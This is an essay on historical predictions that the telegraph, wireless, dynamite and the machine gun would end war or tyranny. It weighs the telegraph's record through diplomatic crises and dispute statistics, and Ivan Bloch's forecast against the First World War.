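# Predictions that new technology would end war and tyranny, and what their record implies for AI

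## What has been predicted, and what would count as the prediction coming true?

Since the mid-nineteenth century, inventors, politicians and journalists have repeatedly predicted that some new technology would end war or bring down despots. In August 1858, a few days after the first transatlantic telegraph cable came ashore, the mayor of New York told the city's council that the cable announced "the reign of lasting peace and good-will to all men". McClenachan printed the message in full in *Detailed Report of the Proceedings Had in Commemoration of the Successful Laying*, the city's official record of the celebrations. In 1912 the wireless pioneer Guglielmo Marconi said that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous", a line that Logan quotes in *Marconi Hoped the Wireless Telegraph Would Make War 'Ridiculous,' Was Adorable*. In June 1989 former president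 Ronald Reagan told a London audience that the revolution in communications was bringing the collapse of totalitarianism nearer, according to Learning on Screen's catalogue entry for the recording, *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London*.

People now make similar predictions about artificial intelligence. Enough time has passed to check the older ones. To check them fairly, we have to establish how much each predictor promised, how the technology was supposed to deliver it, and what would have happened anyway.

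### How much a prediction promises

A strong claim is that a technology will abolish war or tyranny, or make it practically impossible. The mayor's message and Marconi's forecast are both strong claims. A weak claim is only that war or tyranny will become rarer or milder than it would otherwise have been. A conditional claim is that the technology will have such an effect only if people also do something else, such as placing it under international control, which many physicists urged for atomic energy after 1945.

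Speakers shift from one to another, often without seeming to notice. The preface to the same New York report says only that the spread of telegraphs "promises fair to hasten" the day when wars cease, a weaker claim than that the day has come. Orville Wright, who built the first successful airplane with his brother Wilbur, told *Harper's Magazine* in April 1917 that the airplane would have "a tendency to make war impossible", as HistoryNet reports. Two months later, in a letter that Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015) reproduces, Wright recalled that the brothers had expected their invention to "make further wars practically impossible". Another war or two would be consistent with a tendency but not with the stronger wording, which Wright put in the past tense, in the third year of the First World War.

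Conditional claims are easy to miss because the condition is often presented as just one of the predicted events. The Diplomat (2021) describes how Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, came to hope that war would grow so horrifying that the world would come together and ban it. On that account, governments would end war by agreeing to a ban, and explosives would only give them a reason to do so.

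### How the technology was supposed to work

The predictions rest on five mechanisms. Each should, if it works, have its effect in a different place, which makes the mechanisms easier to test.

The first is contact. On this view, distance and ignorance cause hostility, and fast communication removes both. An editorial on the Atlantic cable in the Walt Whitman Archive declared that the British and American peoples felt their "old prejudices and rivalries must be set aside", and that politicians could no longer create bitterness between them. If this view is right, peace should come first to the countries connected by the wires, whatever their weapons.

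Another argument is that war will end because weapons will become too terrible to use. "Perhaps my factories will put an end to war sooner than your congresses," Nobel said, according to lecture notes from Clemson University. He imagined a day when two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, held similar views, according to The Diplomat. The argument only works if both sides can do the damage. If only one army has a terrible weapon, war becomes less dangerous for that army, so any pacifying effect should appear between well-armed rivals and not in, say, colonial campaigns.

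Orville Wright thought airplanes would prevent war by making it futile rather than horrible. Governments would see that they could not win by surprise, presumably because airmen would spot the attack coming, and no country would go to war with another "of equal size" if it could win only by wearing the enemy out. The same reasoning applies to any defense too strong to break. It does not apply to wars between large and small countries, and it assumes that governments can foresee a war of exhaustion and will avoid it. European armies had already been fighting such a war for almost three years when Wright wrote the letter.

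The simplest mechanism is abundance. If countries fight over scarce things, a technology that makes those things abundant removes the motive. Marconi's forecast relied on both abundance and contact, since he expected wireless to help people distribute energy more efficiently and understand one another. Abundance can only affect wars that have a material motive.

In the last mechanism, technology ends tyranny by giving subjects power over their rulers. Information lets them organize and learn what the government hides, and cheap weapons let them shoot back. Reagan's lecture is an example of the information version. Rulers can buy the same equipment, so the outcome depends on which side gains more from it. If the mechanism works, autocratic governments should fall and not come back in another form.

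### What counts as war

Most current figures on war come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden with records going back to 1946. UCDP records a state-based conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force over a stated disagreement about government or territory, and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. It classifies the conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year.

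UCDP counts a conflict as interstate only if the original parties on both sides were governments. If foreign governments send troops into a civil war, UCDP still counts it as a civil war but labels it "internationalized". Battle-related deaths include civilians who die in crossfire or bombing, but UCDP puts the deliberate killing of civilians in a separate category, one-sided violence. Fighting between groups that are not states, such as drug cartels, is a third category. UCDP calls all three together "organized violence". Its coders try to verify every death and prefer moderate figures, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

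Uppsala University's *UCDP* news release reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. Thirteen reached the level of war, the most since 1992. Eight were between states, also a record. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo overview that uses the same data, reports two conflicts between states in 2023 and four in 2024. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) compares the total with 187,000 the year before.

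These numbers are easy to misread. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) described all the deaths as battle-related, although one-sided violence killed some 76,500 of the people counted, many of them in Sudan. Some of the eight interstate conflicts are also not wars in the everyday sense. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but also the border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, and the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthi movement. The last probably counts as interstate because UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, and the Houthis control Yemen's.

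Testing older predictions requires data that go back further. The usual source is Correlates of War, an American project that defines war as sustained combat between organized armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Other datasets use different definitions, and some include disputes in which nobody died, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes research data. War can therefore become rarer by one definition and more common by another over the same years. The number of countries also affects how many conflicts are counted. The United Nations had 55 members at the end of 1946 and has 193 now, so a conflict can break out in many more states.

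None of this matters much for a strong claim, because sixty-five conflicts are too many on any definition, but it matters a great deal for a weak one. Semafor compares the new figures with Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that humanity is becoming less violent and wars rarer, which anthropologists have disputed. Even several bad years do not settle a disagreement about a trend over centuries.

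### What counts as tyranny

People use "tyranny" and "despotism" to condemn governments as much as to describe them, so testing these predictions requires a measurable substitute. The most practical is autocracy, meaning a state whose rulers the people cannot remove through free and fair elections. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden sorts countries into four types of regime.

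- In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose the head of government, or cannot choose the legislature, in elections with more than one party.
- In an electoral autocracy they can vote in such elections, but the elections are not free and fair, or people lack the freedoms of speech and association that would make them meaningful.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections between several parties.
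- A liberal democracy does so too, and in addition courts and the legislature restrain the government, and citizens are equal before the law.

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman et al., 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 35 are closed and 57 are electoral. About 74 percent of the world's population, or 6 billion people, live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Still, there are more than twice as many democracies as there were fifty years ago, when there were only 36.

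These numbers rest on the judgment of more than 4,000 experts, with an average of five for each topic in each country, according to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*. A statistical model then combines their answers and estimates the uncertainty. Nord and colleagues treat 21 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence, and put the possible number of autocracies anywhere from 84 to 105. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who designed the classification, found that it disagrees with other datasets in 7 to 12 percent of cases, counting each country in each year as one case. The share of the world's population living in autocracies is even more sensitive to how countries are classified. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people and counts as an electoral autocracy. Classifying it as a democracy would lower the share from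 74 percent to somewhere in the fifties.

Sharp lines also produce odd results. One version of the data reclassified Zambia from an autocracy to a democracy in 2005, although its score had only risen from 0.49 to just over the threshold of 0.5. Switzerland is classified as a liberal democracy from 1849, though women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The classification is good for large differences over long periods, which is mostly what predictions about the end of tyranny are about. It is less good at showing whether an autocracy has become gentler or crueler, which may decide whether a weak claim came true.

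The fall of a ruler may not bring autocracy closer to ending, because a technology may help bring down one despot only for another to take over, leaving the number of autocracies unchanged.

### Base rates, reference classes and counterfactuals

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and it is a starting point for a forecast. The reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. The counterfactual here is what would have happened without the technology.

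An invented example that uses a real figure from V-Dem shows how the three fit together. Suppose a company says that its messaging service topples autocracies. It points to ten autocracies that began to open up after the service arrived, seven of which became democracies. Nord and colleagues report that autocracies which start to democratize succeed about 70 percent of the time. Seven of the ten would therefore probably have become democracies without the service, so these successes don't show that it had an effect.

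The company could object to the reference class, because most autocracies never start to open. V-Dem identified only three new democratizing countries worldwide in 2025, so for autocracies in general the chance of starting that year was at most about 3 percent. The company has a case for using that comparison if the service got the ten countries started, but not if they were already opening, when the 70 percent is right. Deciding between the two requires finding out what happened in the ten countries and in what order, which the totals don't show.

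Ezra Gannett, a Boston minister, made this kind of base-rate argument, without the arithmetic, in an 1858 discourse on the Atlantic telegraph. He allowed the hope that people would not abuse their new opportunities, but said "their past history should teach us" that abuse was far from improbable.

### The scoring scale

Five verdicts cover the ways a prediction can turn out.

| Verdict | What the evidence has to show |
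|---|---|
| Came true | The predicted outcome happened, and probably would not have happened without the technology. |
| Partly true | The technology brought about something smaller or narrower than the prediction: fewer wars, peace among some countries only, or freedom that did not last. |
| No clear effect | The predicted outcome did not happen, and reasonably good evidence reveals no push in either direction. |
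| The reverse happened | The technology made war more frequent or more deadly, or made autocratic rulers more secure. |
| Cannot be judged | The prediction is too vague, nobody met its condition, or the evidence cannot separate the technology from other causes. |

The scale covers causes as well as outcomes, because a predicted outcome can happen for reasons unrelated to the technology. The mayor of New York also expected the cable to bring perpetual peace between Britain and the United States. The two countries have not fought each other since 1858, but they had already been at peace since 1815.

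The scale above has no plain "false" verdict because a strong claim can fail completely while a weaker version of it holds. Suppose there would have been ten wars in a generation without some invention, and there were six with it. The claim that the invention would abolish war failed, but the claim that it would make war rarer was correct, and people who would have died in the other four wars are alive because of it. The prediction therefore counts as "partly true". Anyone who only counts wars will still think the invention failed, because history books don't record the wars it prevented.

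The same feature makes weak claims hard to refute. A single war disproves a strong claim, but however many wars break out, defenders of a weak claim can always say that there would otherwise have been more. Anyone who falls back from the strong claim to the weak one after a war breaks out must therefore give some evidence about the wars that did not happen.

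## Did the telegraph and the wireless make nations more peaceful?

An electric telegraph sends text along a wire as coded pulses of current. In 1847, when commercial telegraphy was barely a year old, one writer already credited it with "producing Harmony among Men and Nations" (quoted in Du Boff 2009, *The Telegraph in Nineteenth-Century America*).

### What people said in 1858

The hopes peaked in August 1858, when two ships finished laying a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. One forecast declared it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" now that all the nations of the earth had such an instrument for exchanging thoughts. The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001), an extract from Tom Standage's history of the telegraph, quotes the line without naming its writer. It probably comes from Briggs and Maverick's *The story of the telegraph, and a history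 of the great Atlantic cable*, published in New York in 1858. Gannett, the Boston minister, made a similar claim three days after the ships finished: "Men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another."

Other writers were thinking mainly of Britain and the United States. Scientific American's *The Atlantic Cable Laid!* called the cable "a bond of peace between the nations" because resentment would have no time to build up, since "difficulties will be explained in a few hours". The London *Times* thought the cable had "half undone the Declaration of 1776". The Brooklyn editorial in the Walt Whitman Archive asked why people were so excited about a cable that would not bring most of them "one iota of personal benefit", and concluded that they were celebrating the union of the "Anglo-Saxon race". By that account, the crowds were expressing an affection they already felt at least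 as much as they were predicting what the cable would do.

Railways and steamships had raised similar hopes a generation earlier. In 1832 the French engineer Michel Chevalier proposed a network of railways and steamship lines around the Mediterranean to reconcile Europe with the East. Richard Cobden, the English free-trade campaigner, wrote in 1835 that foreign merchants went home from Britain's factories as missionaries of "freedom, peace, and good government", and that British steamboats and railroads advertised the country's institutions. But Prussia moved its armies by rail in the wars of 1866 and 1870.

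Henry David Thoreau, however, had doubted in 1854 that faster contact was worth much. American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* paraphrases him as saying that the English and the Americans might have no more news for one another than Texans had for people in Maine. Gannett, despite his confidence about talking, also warned that knowledge is "often a cause of increased vice and misery".

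The 1858 cable barely worked. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President James Buchanan took sixteen and a half hours to transmit, and the line went dead on September 1, before the company had opened it to the public. A lasting connection came only in July 1866, when, Picker notes in *Threads across the Ocean*, much of the celebratory verse and prose of 1858 reappeared with slight changes. Any test of the Atlantic cable's effect on peace therefore has to start in 1866, although telegraph lines had linked European countries since about 1850.

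### From faster messages to fewer wars

The argument behind these forecasts was roughly that faster messages would let governments clear up misunderstandings before they fought over them. Merchants and newspaper readers would also learn more about other countries, which would increase trade and sympathy. Governments would then have fewer reasons to go to war, and their citizens would be less eager for it.

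The telegraph cut the time it took messages to travel between capitals from weeks or months to less than a day, according to *Under the Wire* (Steury, 2004), a review of the book of the same name. But Secretary of State William Seward's first coded telegram to France, in November 1866, cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary.

There is also decent evidence that the telegraph increased trade. *Information in the First Globalization* (Cotterlaz and Fize, 2021) could separate the effect of better information from that of cheaper communication because pairs of countries got telegraph lines and news agencies at different times. It found that trade grew about 30 percent more between countries that a news agency covered. Strictly, this is an effect of news, but the agencies relied on the telegraph to deliver it.

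It is harder to establish whether trade then prevents war. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) presents a model in which trade makes alliances more stable and gives countries less reason to attack their allies. In the paper's historical data, two countries were less likely to go to war with each other when they traded more. Part of this correlation may arise because merchants prefer to trade where they expect peace. Also, the sharp drop in interstate wars that the model is meant to explain came after 1950, long after the telegraph had spread.

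The weakest part of the argument, about misunderstandings, assumes that governments fight because they misread each other and that they will believe what a rival tells them. Faster messages do little to dissuade a government that wants a war or suspects its rival is bluffing.

### What Norman Angell said about finance

The British journalist Norman Angell made the most famous version of the trade argument in *The Great Illusion* (1910). The illusion is the belief that conquest makes a nation richer. Angell argued that the telegraph and modern credit had tied the main financial centers so closely together that a conqueror could not rob one without hurting itself. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread to German banks, and German business would lose more than the army had gained. Annexing a province would not enrich the conqueror either, because the inhabitants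 would still own its land and factories.

Angell hoped that governments would stop fighting for gain once they understood that war would bring them none. His claim depended on the people who decide on war changing their minds. People often say that he declared war impossible and that 1914 proved him wrong, but he denied ever having said so. When the *Daily Mail* attributed that view to him in 1911, he replied that war was not only possible but "extremely likely".

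The book's financial argument held up rather well. The London Stock Exchange closed within days of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia in July 1914, and the war left winners and losers alike deep in debt. But the governments that went to war that summer did so mainly for reasons other than profit. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, and Russia did not want to back down again. Arguing that conquest is unprofitable does little to prevent wars that people start out of fear or for prestige.

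### Five crises

Nickles's *Under the Wire* (2003), which Steury reviewed, is the closest study of how the telegraph affected diplomacy. Its case studies include a war that began before the telegraph existed and a crisis that broke out while the Atlantic cable was not working.

In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the restrictions on neutral trade that had angered the United States. Two days later Congress declared war, unaware of the announcement because news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. This is the optimists' best case, but President James Madison kept fighting after the news arrived, partly because the British navy was still forcing sailors off American ships into its own service. A telegraph cable might have prevented the declaration of war, or only postponed it.

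The *Trent* affair, by contrast, suggests that slow communication can help keep the peace. On November 8, 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The news took almost three weeks to reach London. Britain then demanded the envoys' release and sent troops to Canada. Prince Albert softened the wording of the demand, which took more than two weeks to reach Washington, and Abraham Lincoln's cabinet agreed to free the men on December 26. Tempers cooled on both sides during those seven weeks. With a working transatlantic cable, each government would have had to answer the other while its newspapers were at their angriest.

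These two cases are consistent. The message delayed at sea in 1812 was a concession, while in 1861 it was an insult followed by an ultimatum. A cable would have sped up both kinds of message, so its effect on peace depends on what governments have to tell each other. Steury adds that public opinion, which had generally formed after a crisis ended, now became a factor during it. Diplomats came to miss the weeks that slow messages had given them to reflect.

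In July 1870 the telegraph helped provoke a war between France and Prussia by quickly spreading a misunderstanding that one side had created on purpose. At the spa town of Ems, the French ambassador demanded that King Wilhelm of Prussia promise that no relative of his would ever again seek the Spanish throne. The king declined, and an aide telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister. Bismarck shortened it so that the refusal read like a snub, and gave it to the press. France declared war six days after the meeting. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* says that the telegram played a significant role in the outbreak, which seems fair, though both governments were already prepared to fight.

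Writers disagree most about July 1914. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) blames the diplomats' failure mainly on their inability to cope with the volume and speed of telegrams. Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, reports that recent histories take the milder view that the flood of messages added to the confusion and anxiety. On July 27 the French ambassador in St. Petersburg wrote of feeling overwhelmed by telegrams and calls. But Steury thinks that speed "certainly was not the issue", since Vienna took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum. An American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, even sent Washington a warning of war by letter, which arrived the day before the war began.

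Steury is right about the first three weeks, but events moved very fast after the ultimatum of July 23. Austria-Hungary declared war by telegram on July 28, and a week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war. During those days Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, who were cousins by marriage, telegraphed each other in English as "Willy" and "Nicky". Some of their messages crossed, which confused matters.

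For one evening the telegraph helped keep the peace, as its admirers had hoped it would. On July 29 the Tsar approved a general mobilization of the Russian army, but the Kaiser persuaded him by telegram to withdraw the order. The next afternoon the foreign minister, backed by the generals, persuaded the Tsar to mobilize after all, and the order was telegraphed across the empire.

More such messages might have saved the peace only if the senders meant them. The German chancellor drafted the Kaiser's first telegram, and historians have argued over the motive for a century, according to Žukas. The American historian Harry Elmer Barnes, writing in 1925, considered the exchange a sincere dialogue. Fritz Fischer, whose 1961 book put the main blame for the war on Germany, called the Kaiser's efforts "a theatrical performance" meant to make Russia look like the aggressor. If Fischer was right, there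 was no misunderstanding for the telegraph to clear up. More recent historians treat the telegrams as one episode among many.

The telegraph also helped widen the war. In wartime the British came close to monopolizing it, though Gannett had told the Boston congregation that no government could. The Royal Navy cut Germany's undersea cables, so the Germans had to send messages to their Washington embassy over British-controlled lines. In early 1917 British codebreakers read an offer from the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, to help Mexico recover territory from the United States if Mexico joined the war. They passed it to Washington, it appeared in the press on March 1, and the United States declared war about a month later. German submarine attacks on neutral shipping were at least as important a cause of that declaration.

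Five crises cannot show how often the telegraph helped or hurt. Historians write about crises that led to war or nearly did, and a dispute that two foreign ministries settled by cable in an afternoon leaves little to write about. This selection probably makes the telegraph look worse than it was.

### Counting disputes instead of telling stories

In a doctoral dissertation at Seoul National University, *Nexus between Inter-state Communication Networks and International Conflicts*, Cho (2023) tried to avoid this problem by looking at pairs of states in general between 1849 and 1914. Cho recorded when a telegraph route first connected each pair, directly or through other countries. Britain and Spain, for example, count as connected from 1854, when a line from France reached Spain. Cho then counted each pair's militarized disputes before and after the connection, using Correlates of War data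 that range from threats and shows of force to full war. Cho repeated the comparison over ten time spans, from one year on either side of the connection to ten years on either side.

Pairs of countries that got a telegraph connection were probably not typical. They may have already traded more, for instance, and trade itself could affect conflict. Cho therefore used matching, which weighted the cases so that connected and unconnected pairs resembled each other in distance, trade, alliances, diplomatic ties and recent disputes. Connected pairs had seemed to have fewer disputes over some time spans, but matching removed almost all of the difference. A small decline remained over a few time spans, but it depended on a handful of influential cases.

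Two narrower results point toward more conflict. Minor disputes, in which neither side made a show of force, became slightly more common about five years after a connection. Disputes also increased between the three "hub" states that Cho says controlled the network (Britain, Germany and the United States) and the states that depended on their lines. Cho argues that the hubs were more willing to attack because they could read or block other countries' messages. Governments valued cables for control. During the Indian rebellion of 1857, a message from Lucknow asking for help took 40 days to reach the nearest telegraph station in Europe, at Trieste, and Britain then spent vast sums on a reliable connection to India.

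The hub result is much less convincing than the general one. Cho left France out of the hubs, despite its long lines and heavy traffic, because its army had made little use of the telegraph in war. Cho thus chose the hubs partly for using the telegraph well in war, so it is less surprising that, by Cho's count, they won 102 of 127 wars. They were also rich, well-armed powers that would probably have won most of those wars anyway. Cho writes in the dissertation's abstract that the telegraph increased armed conflict, but the test of all pairs does not support that.

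The general result has limits too. Cho points out that telegraph lines in the 1840s were very different from those in 1900, and that any effect might come from newspapers and public opinion rather than from diplomats. Matching can correct only for measured differences. A study of pairs of countries can also miss effects on the whole system. In 1914, for example, messages between the allies Berlin and Vienna mattered as much as those between enemies.

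### Marconi and the wireless

Wireless telegraphy sends the same coded text by radio waves, without a cable. Marconi predicted in 1912 that it would make war "ridiculous", but his forecast depended partly on sending energy by radio waves too. According to Logan, Marconi expected the new era to free people from many of "the burdens imposed by present economic conditions". Wireless power never became practical on anything like that scale, so nobody can test that part of the prediction.

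The part of the prediction about communication failed within two years. Wireless had one advantage for peace over cables, since an enemy could not cut it, but anyone with a receiver could listen. In August 1914, Russian commanders in East Prussia radioed orders without encoding them, and the Germans used the intercepted messages to help destroy a Russian army at Tannenberg.

The military uses were foreseeable in 1912. The Royal Navy had been one of Marconi's first large customers, and the Italian army was already using wireless in its war against the Ottoman Empire in Libya. Logan objects more broadly that better communication also helps people threaten each other and make secret plans. Radio later let governments address whole populations at once, which mattered more for their power at home than for relations between states.

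### Verdicts, and what nobody can know

| Claim | Did it happen? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Railways and steamships will bring nations together in peace | No | Cannot be judged |
| Old hostilities cannot survive the telegraph | No | No clear effect |
| The Atlantic cable will keep Britain and the United States at peace | Yes | Cannot be judged |
| Governments will give up wars of gain once they see that conquest does not pay | Not by 1914 | Cannot be judged |
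| Wireless will make war impossible | No | Cannot be judged |

The strong claims about the telegraph and wireless were wrong, and the verdicts concern only weaker versions that may still hold. For the telegraph, "no clear effect" rests mostly on Cho's test of all pairs, and the crises give evidence both ways. Wireless spread alongside aircraft, submarines and a world war, so its own effect is very hard to isolate. The effect of railways is also very hard to isolate, because they carried both traders and armies.

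A weaker claim, that the telegraph prevented some wars, could still be true. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 fit a simple model from the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars break out at random around a steady average rate, here about one every two years. The model would predict roughly 25 wars between the success of the Atlantic cable in 1866 and the summer of 1914. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about five, the square root of 25. The telegraph could therefore have prevented one war in five, or added as many, and a count of wars would probably not reveal it.

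Only one prediction in the table came true, that Britain and the United States would stay at peace, but they were already at peace before the cable was laid. Their most dangerous quarrel after 1858 was the *Trent* affair, which they settled while the cable was not working.

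## Did high explosives and the machine gun make war too terrible to fight?

Hopes that the telegraph would bring peace depended on governments understanding each other better. In the same decades, other people hoped that fear would prevent war, because nobody would dare to use weapons once they became destructive enough. Writers now often credit this idea to Alfred Nobel, who patented dynamite in 1867; Richard Gatling, who patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862; and Hiram Maxim, who built the first fully automatic one in the 1880s. But the three did not all make the same claim, and Maxim may not have made any such claim.

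### What the inventors said

Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian novelist and peace campaigner, recalled Nobel telling her in Zurich in 1892 that his factories might end war sooner than her peace congresses. In her account, he thought civilized nations would probably "recoil with horror and disband their troops" once armies could destroy each other instantly. According to National Geographic (2017), he made the remark about factories in a letter to her, which Andrews, on the History Channel's website, dates to 1890. Von Suttner's date fits better, because Nobel spoke of "your" congresses and she only began organizing for peace in 1891.

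No weapon of Nobel's time was terrible enough to end war. Dynamite was used mainly in mines and tunnels, and the smokeless powder he also made only improved ordinary guns. Nobel seems to have known he had not invented such a weapon, since a biographical entry from H.W. Wilson quotes his wish to invent "a substance or a machine with such terrible power" that war would become impossible.

A few months after the Zurich conversation, Nobel was relying on a treaty instead. In January 1893 he wrote to von Suttner that wars would become impossible if all states agreed to turn against the first aggressor, and that he wanted to found a peace prize. *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (Peter Nobel, 2001) quotes Alfred Nobel's will, which rewards work for smaller standing armies and for "the holding and promotion of peace congresses". He also bought the Bofors arms foundry shortly before he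 died.

Gatling promised much less than an end to war. In a letter of 1877, which American Heritage quotes, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and come back wounded, sick or dead, mostly from disease. He thought a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely "supersede the necessity of large armies" and so expose fewer men to danger. He was explaining his motives fifteen years after the invention.

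Gatling's reasoning works only if one side has the gun. If both have it, each soldier's firepower rises a hundredfold in both armies, and the general with more men still has the advantage. The gun also had uses outside war. That August, after a railroad strike turned violent, the Gatling Gun Company urged the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad to prepare "to meet violence by superior force and skill", in a letter reproduced in the blog post *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013).

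The evidence suggests that Maxim was motivated by money. In *A Kick That Killed Millions*, a newspaper account from 1915, he recalled a friend telling him to give up electrical devices if he wanted to make a fortune. In American Heritage's version, the friend advised him to help Europeans "cut each other's throats with greater facility". The Diplomat credits Maxim with the same hopes as Nobel but does not quote him. Journalists did claim that his guns promoted peace. In 1897 the *New York Times* called them "peace-producing and peace-retaining terrors" because they made rulers think harder before going to war. Later writers may have attributed the newspapers' claims to Maxim himself.

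### Bloch's argument

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, worked out the idea far more carefully. He spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war, and the last volume came out in English in 1899. The British journalist W. T. Stead chose the English title and opened the book with a "free rendering" of his conversations with Bloch. The book's boldest statements, such as "There will be no war in the future", come from those conversations.

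In *Is War Now Impossible?*, Bloch was writing only about war between great powers, above all Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia, and not about colonial campaigns or "frontier brawls". When Stead mentioned Rudyard Kipling's hope for a machine that would kill half the combatants in every battle, Bloch replied that Omdurman had come close. In that 1898 battle in Sudan, a British and Egyptian army killed some 10,000 men and lost about 50. Bloch thought the Sudanese would never face modern rifles again. He was probably right, but Omdurman gave the British no reason to avoid another such war.

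His argument starts with the magazine rifle, which fires several shots without reloading. By his figures, a soldier could shoot twelve times as fast as in 1870, and the bullet flew so flat that it would hit anyone in its path for 660 yards. Older bullets had passed over most people's heads. With smokeless powder, there was no longer a cloud of smoke to reveal where a shot had come from or to hide the target from the shooter. These changes helped a man lying in a trench more than a man running toward it.

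Attackers would therefore have to cross what Bloch called a fire zone. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench would put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed only 300 yards. By another estimate, attackers needed to outnumber defenders eight to one. No great power could manage that along a whole frontier, so both sides would dig in. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," Bloch told Stead. When Stead asked whether countries might then fight with smaller armies, as Gatling had hoped, Bloch said no, because an attacker would need every man available.

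Bloch predicted that battles would last for days and settle nothing, so the war would go on for years. The two alliances would have more than ten million men under arms, at £4 million a day. A year of that would cost more than all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878. Mobilization would take the men who brought in the harvest, and war would cut off imports. By Bloch's figures, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days in 1895 with only its own wheat. Hunger would be worst in the industrial cities, where socialists were strongest. Bloch said the future of war was "not fighting, but famine", and that it would end in revolution.

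Bloch concluded that the great powers could not go to war, since "no nation willingly commits suicide", but by "impossible" he meant that nobody could win such a war. He told Stead that nations were quite capable of starting one, and he warned in his preface that war could break out even if people knew it would be ruinous. The Spectator noticed this in November 1899, reading Bloch as saying that war would be impossible if rulers and peoples grasped his argument. This conditional claim resembles the one Norman Angell made a decade later.

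Some of Bloch's numbers are questionable. He told Stead that French artillery was 116 times deadlier than in 1870, and moments later that a battery was twelve to fifteen times as powerful as it had been thirty years before. His casualty estimates also make little allowance for frightened men shooting badly. But his argument depends only on the defense having a large advantage, and soldiers also saw this advantage. In 1895 the former Confederate cavalry general Fitzhugh Lee wrote that future armies "will thrust only when the enemy rushes upon them" (quoted in the University of Houston's *Predicting Warcraft*).

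### The attempt to agree at The Hague

If Bloch was right, the powers were spending £250 million a year preparing for a war they could not fight, and they should have welcomed an agreement to stop. In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia proposed a conference to limit armaments. Eurozine's *Overcoming war* calls Bloch the conference's intellectual father, and the Tsar had passed Bloch's book to the war ministry for review. *A Carnival of Destruction* (Bergstrom, 2011) also gives a more practical motive. Germany and Austria-Hungary had acquired expensive rapid-fire artillery, and Russia did not want it used.

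The delegates met at The Hague in 1899. Bloch gave four evening lectures there, according to *Memoirs of Bertha von Suttner* (1910), but the conference rejected the limits on armaments. Bergstrom writes that most delegations opposed even narrow bans on new rifles, explosives and submarines. They restricted only weapons that armies had used little or not at all. They banned bombing from balloons for five years, and also banned projectiles that spread poison gas and bullets that flatten inside the body. Britain refused to give up the bullets, saying it needed them against "fanatical" natives in colonial uprisings. The conference's most important achievement was a permanent court of arbitration, which states could use if they chose.

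A second conference, in 1907, did little more. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan and was no longer interested in limits. Several leading powers did not renew the ban on bombing from the air, and the main new restriction was on naval mines that stayed live after breaking loose. The First World War began before a third conference could meet. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. This went against the purpose of the 1899 gas ban but arguably not its wording, which covered only projectiles.

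The two conferences were a fair test of whether governments believed Bloch, because a state that thinks a weapon has made war unwinnable loses little by agreeing to stop buying more of it. In 1899 the great powers still expected to use their rifles and guns.

### Bloch's forecast and the First World War

By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea, and for more than three years neither side moved the line very far. Bloch (1900), *Modern weapons and modern war*, had forecast this stalemate. The scholar Charles Gannon, in comments introducing an online extract, calls the forecast "almost flawless". That is fair for the predictions about trenches and the length of the war, but less so for other parts of the argument.

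Bloch expected armies to give up frontal attacks "for ever" after one or two slaughters. On July 1, 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army had about 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing, and it kept attacking until November. When Stead suggested that armies might run out of ammunition, Bloch answered that there is "always plenty" of powder and shot, but within months of the start of the war Britain, France and Russia were all short of shells. Bloch also doubted that even the richest power could stand the expense, but governments borrowed, taxed and printed money, and kept fighting for four years.

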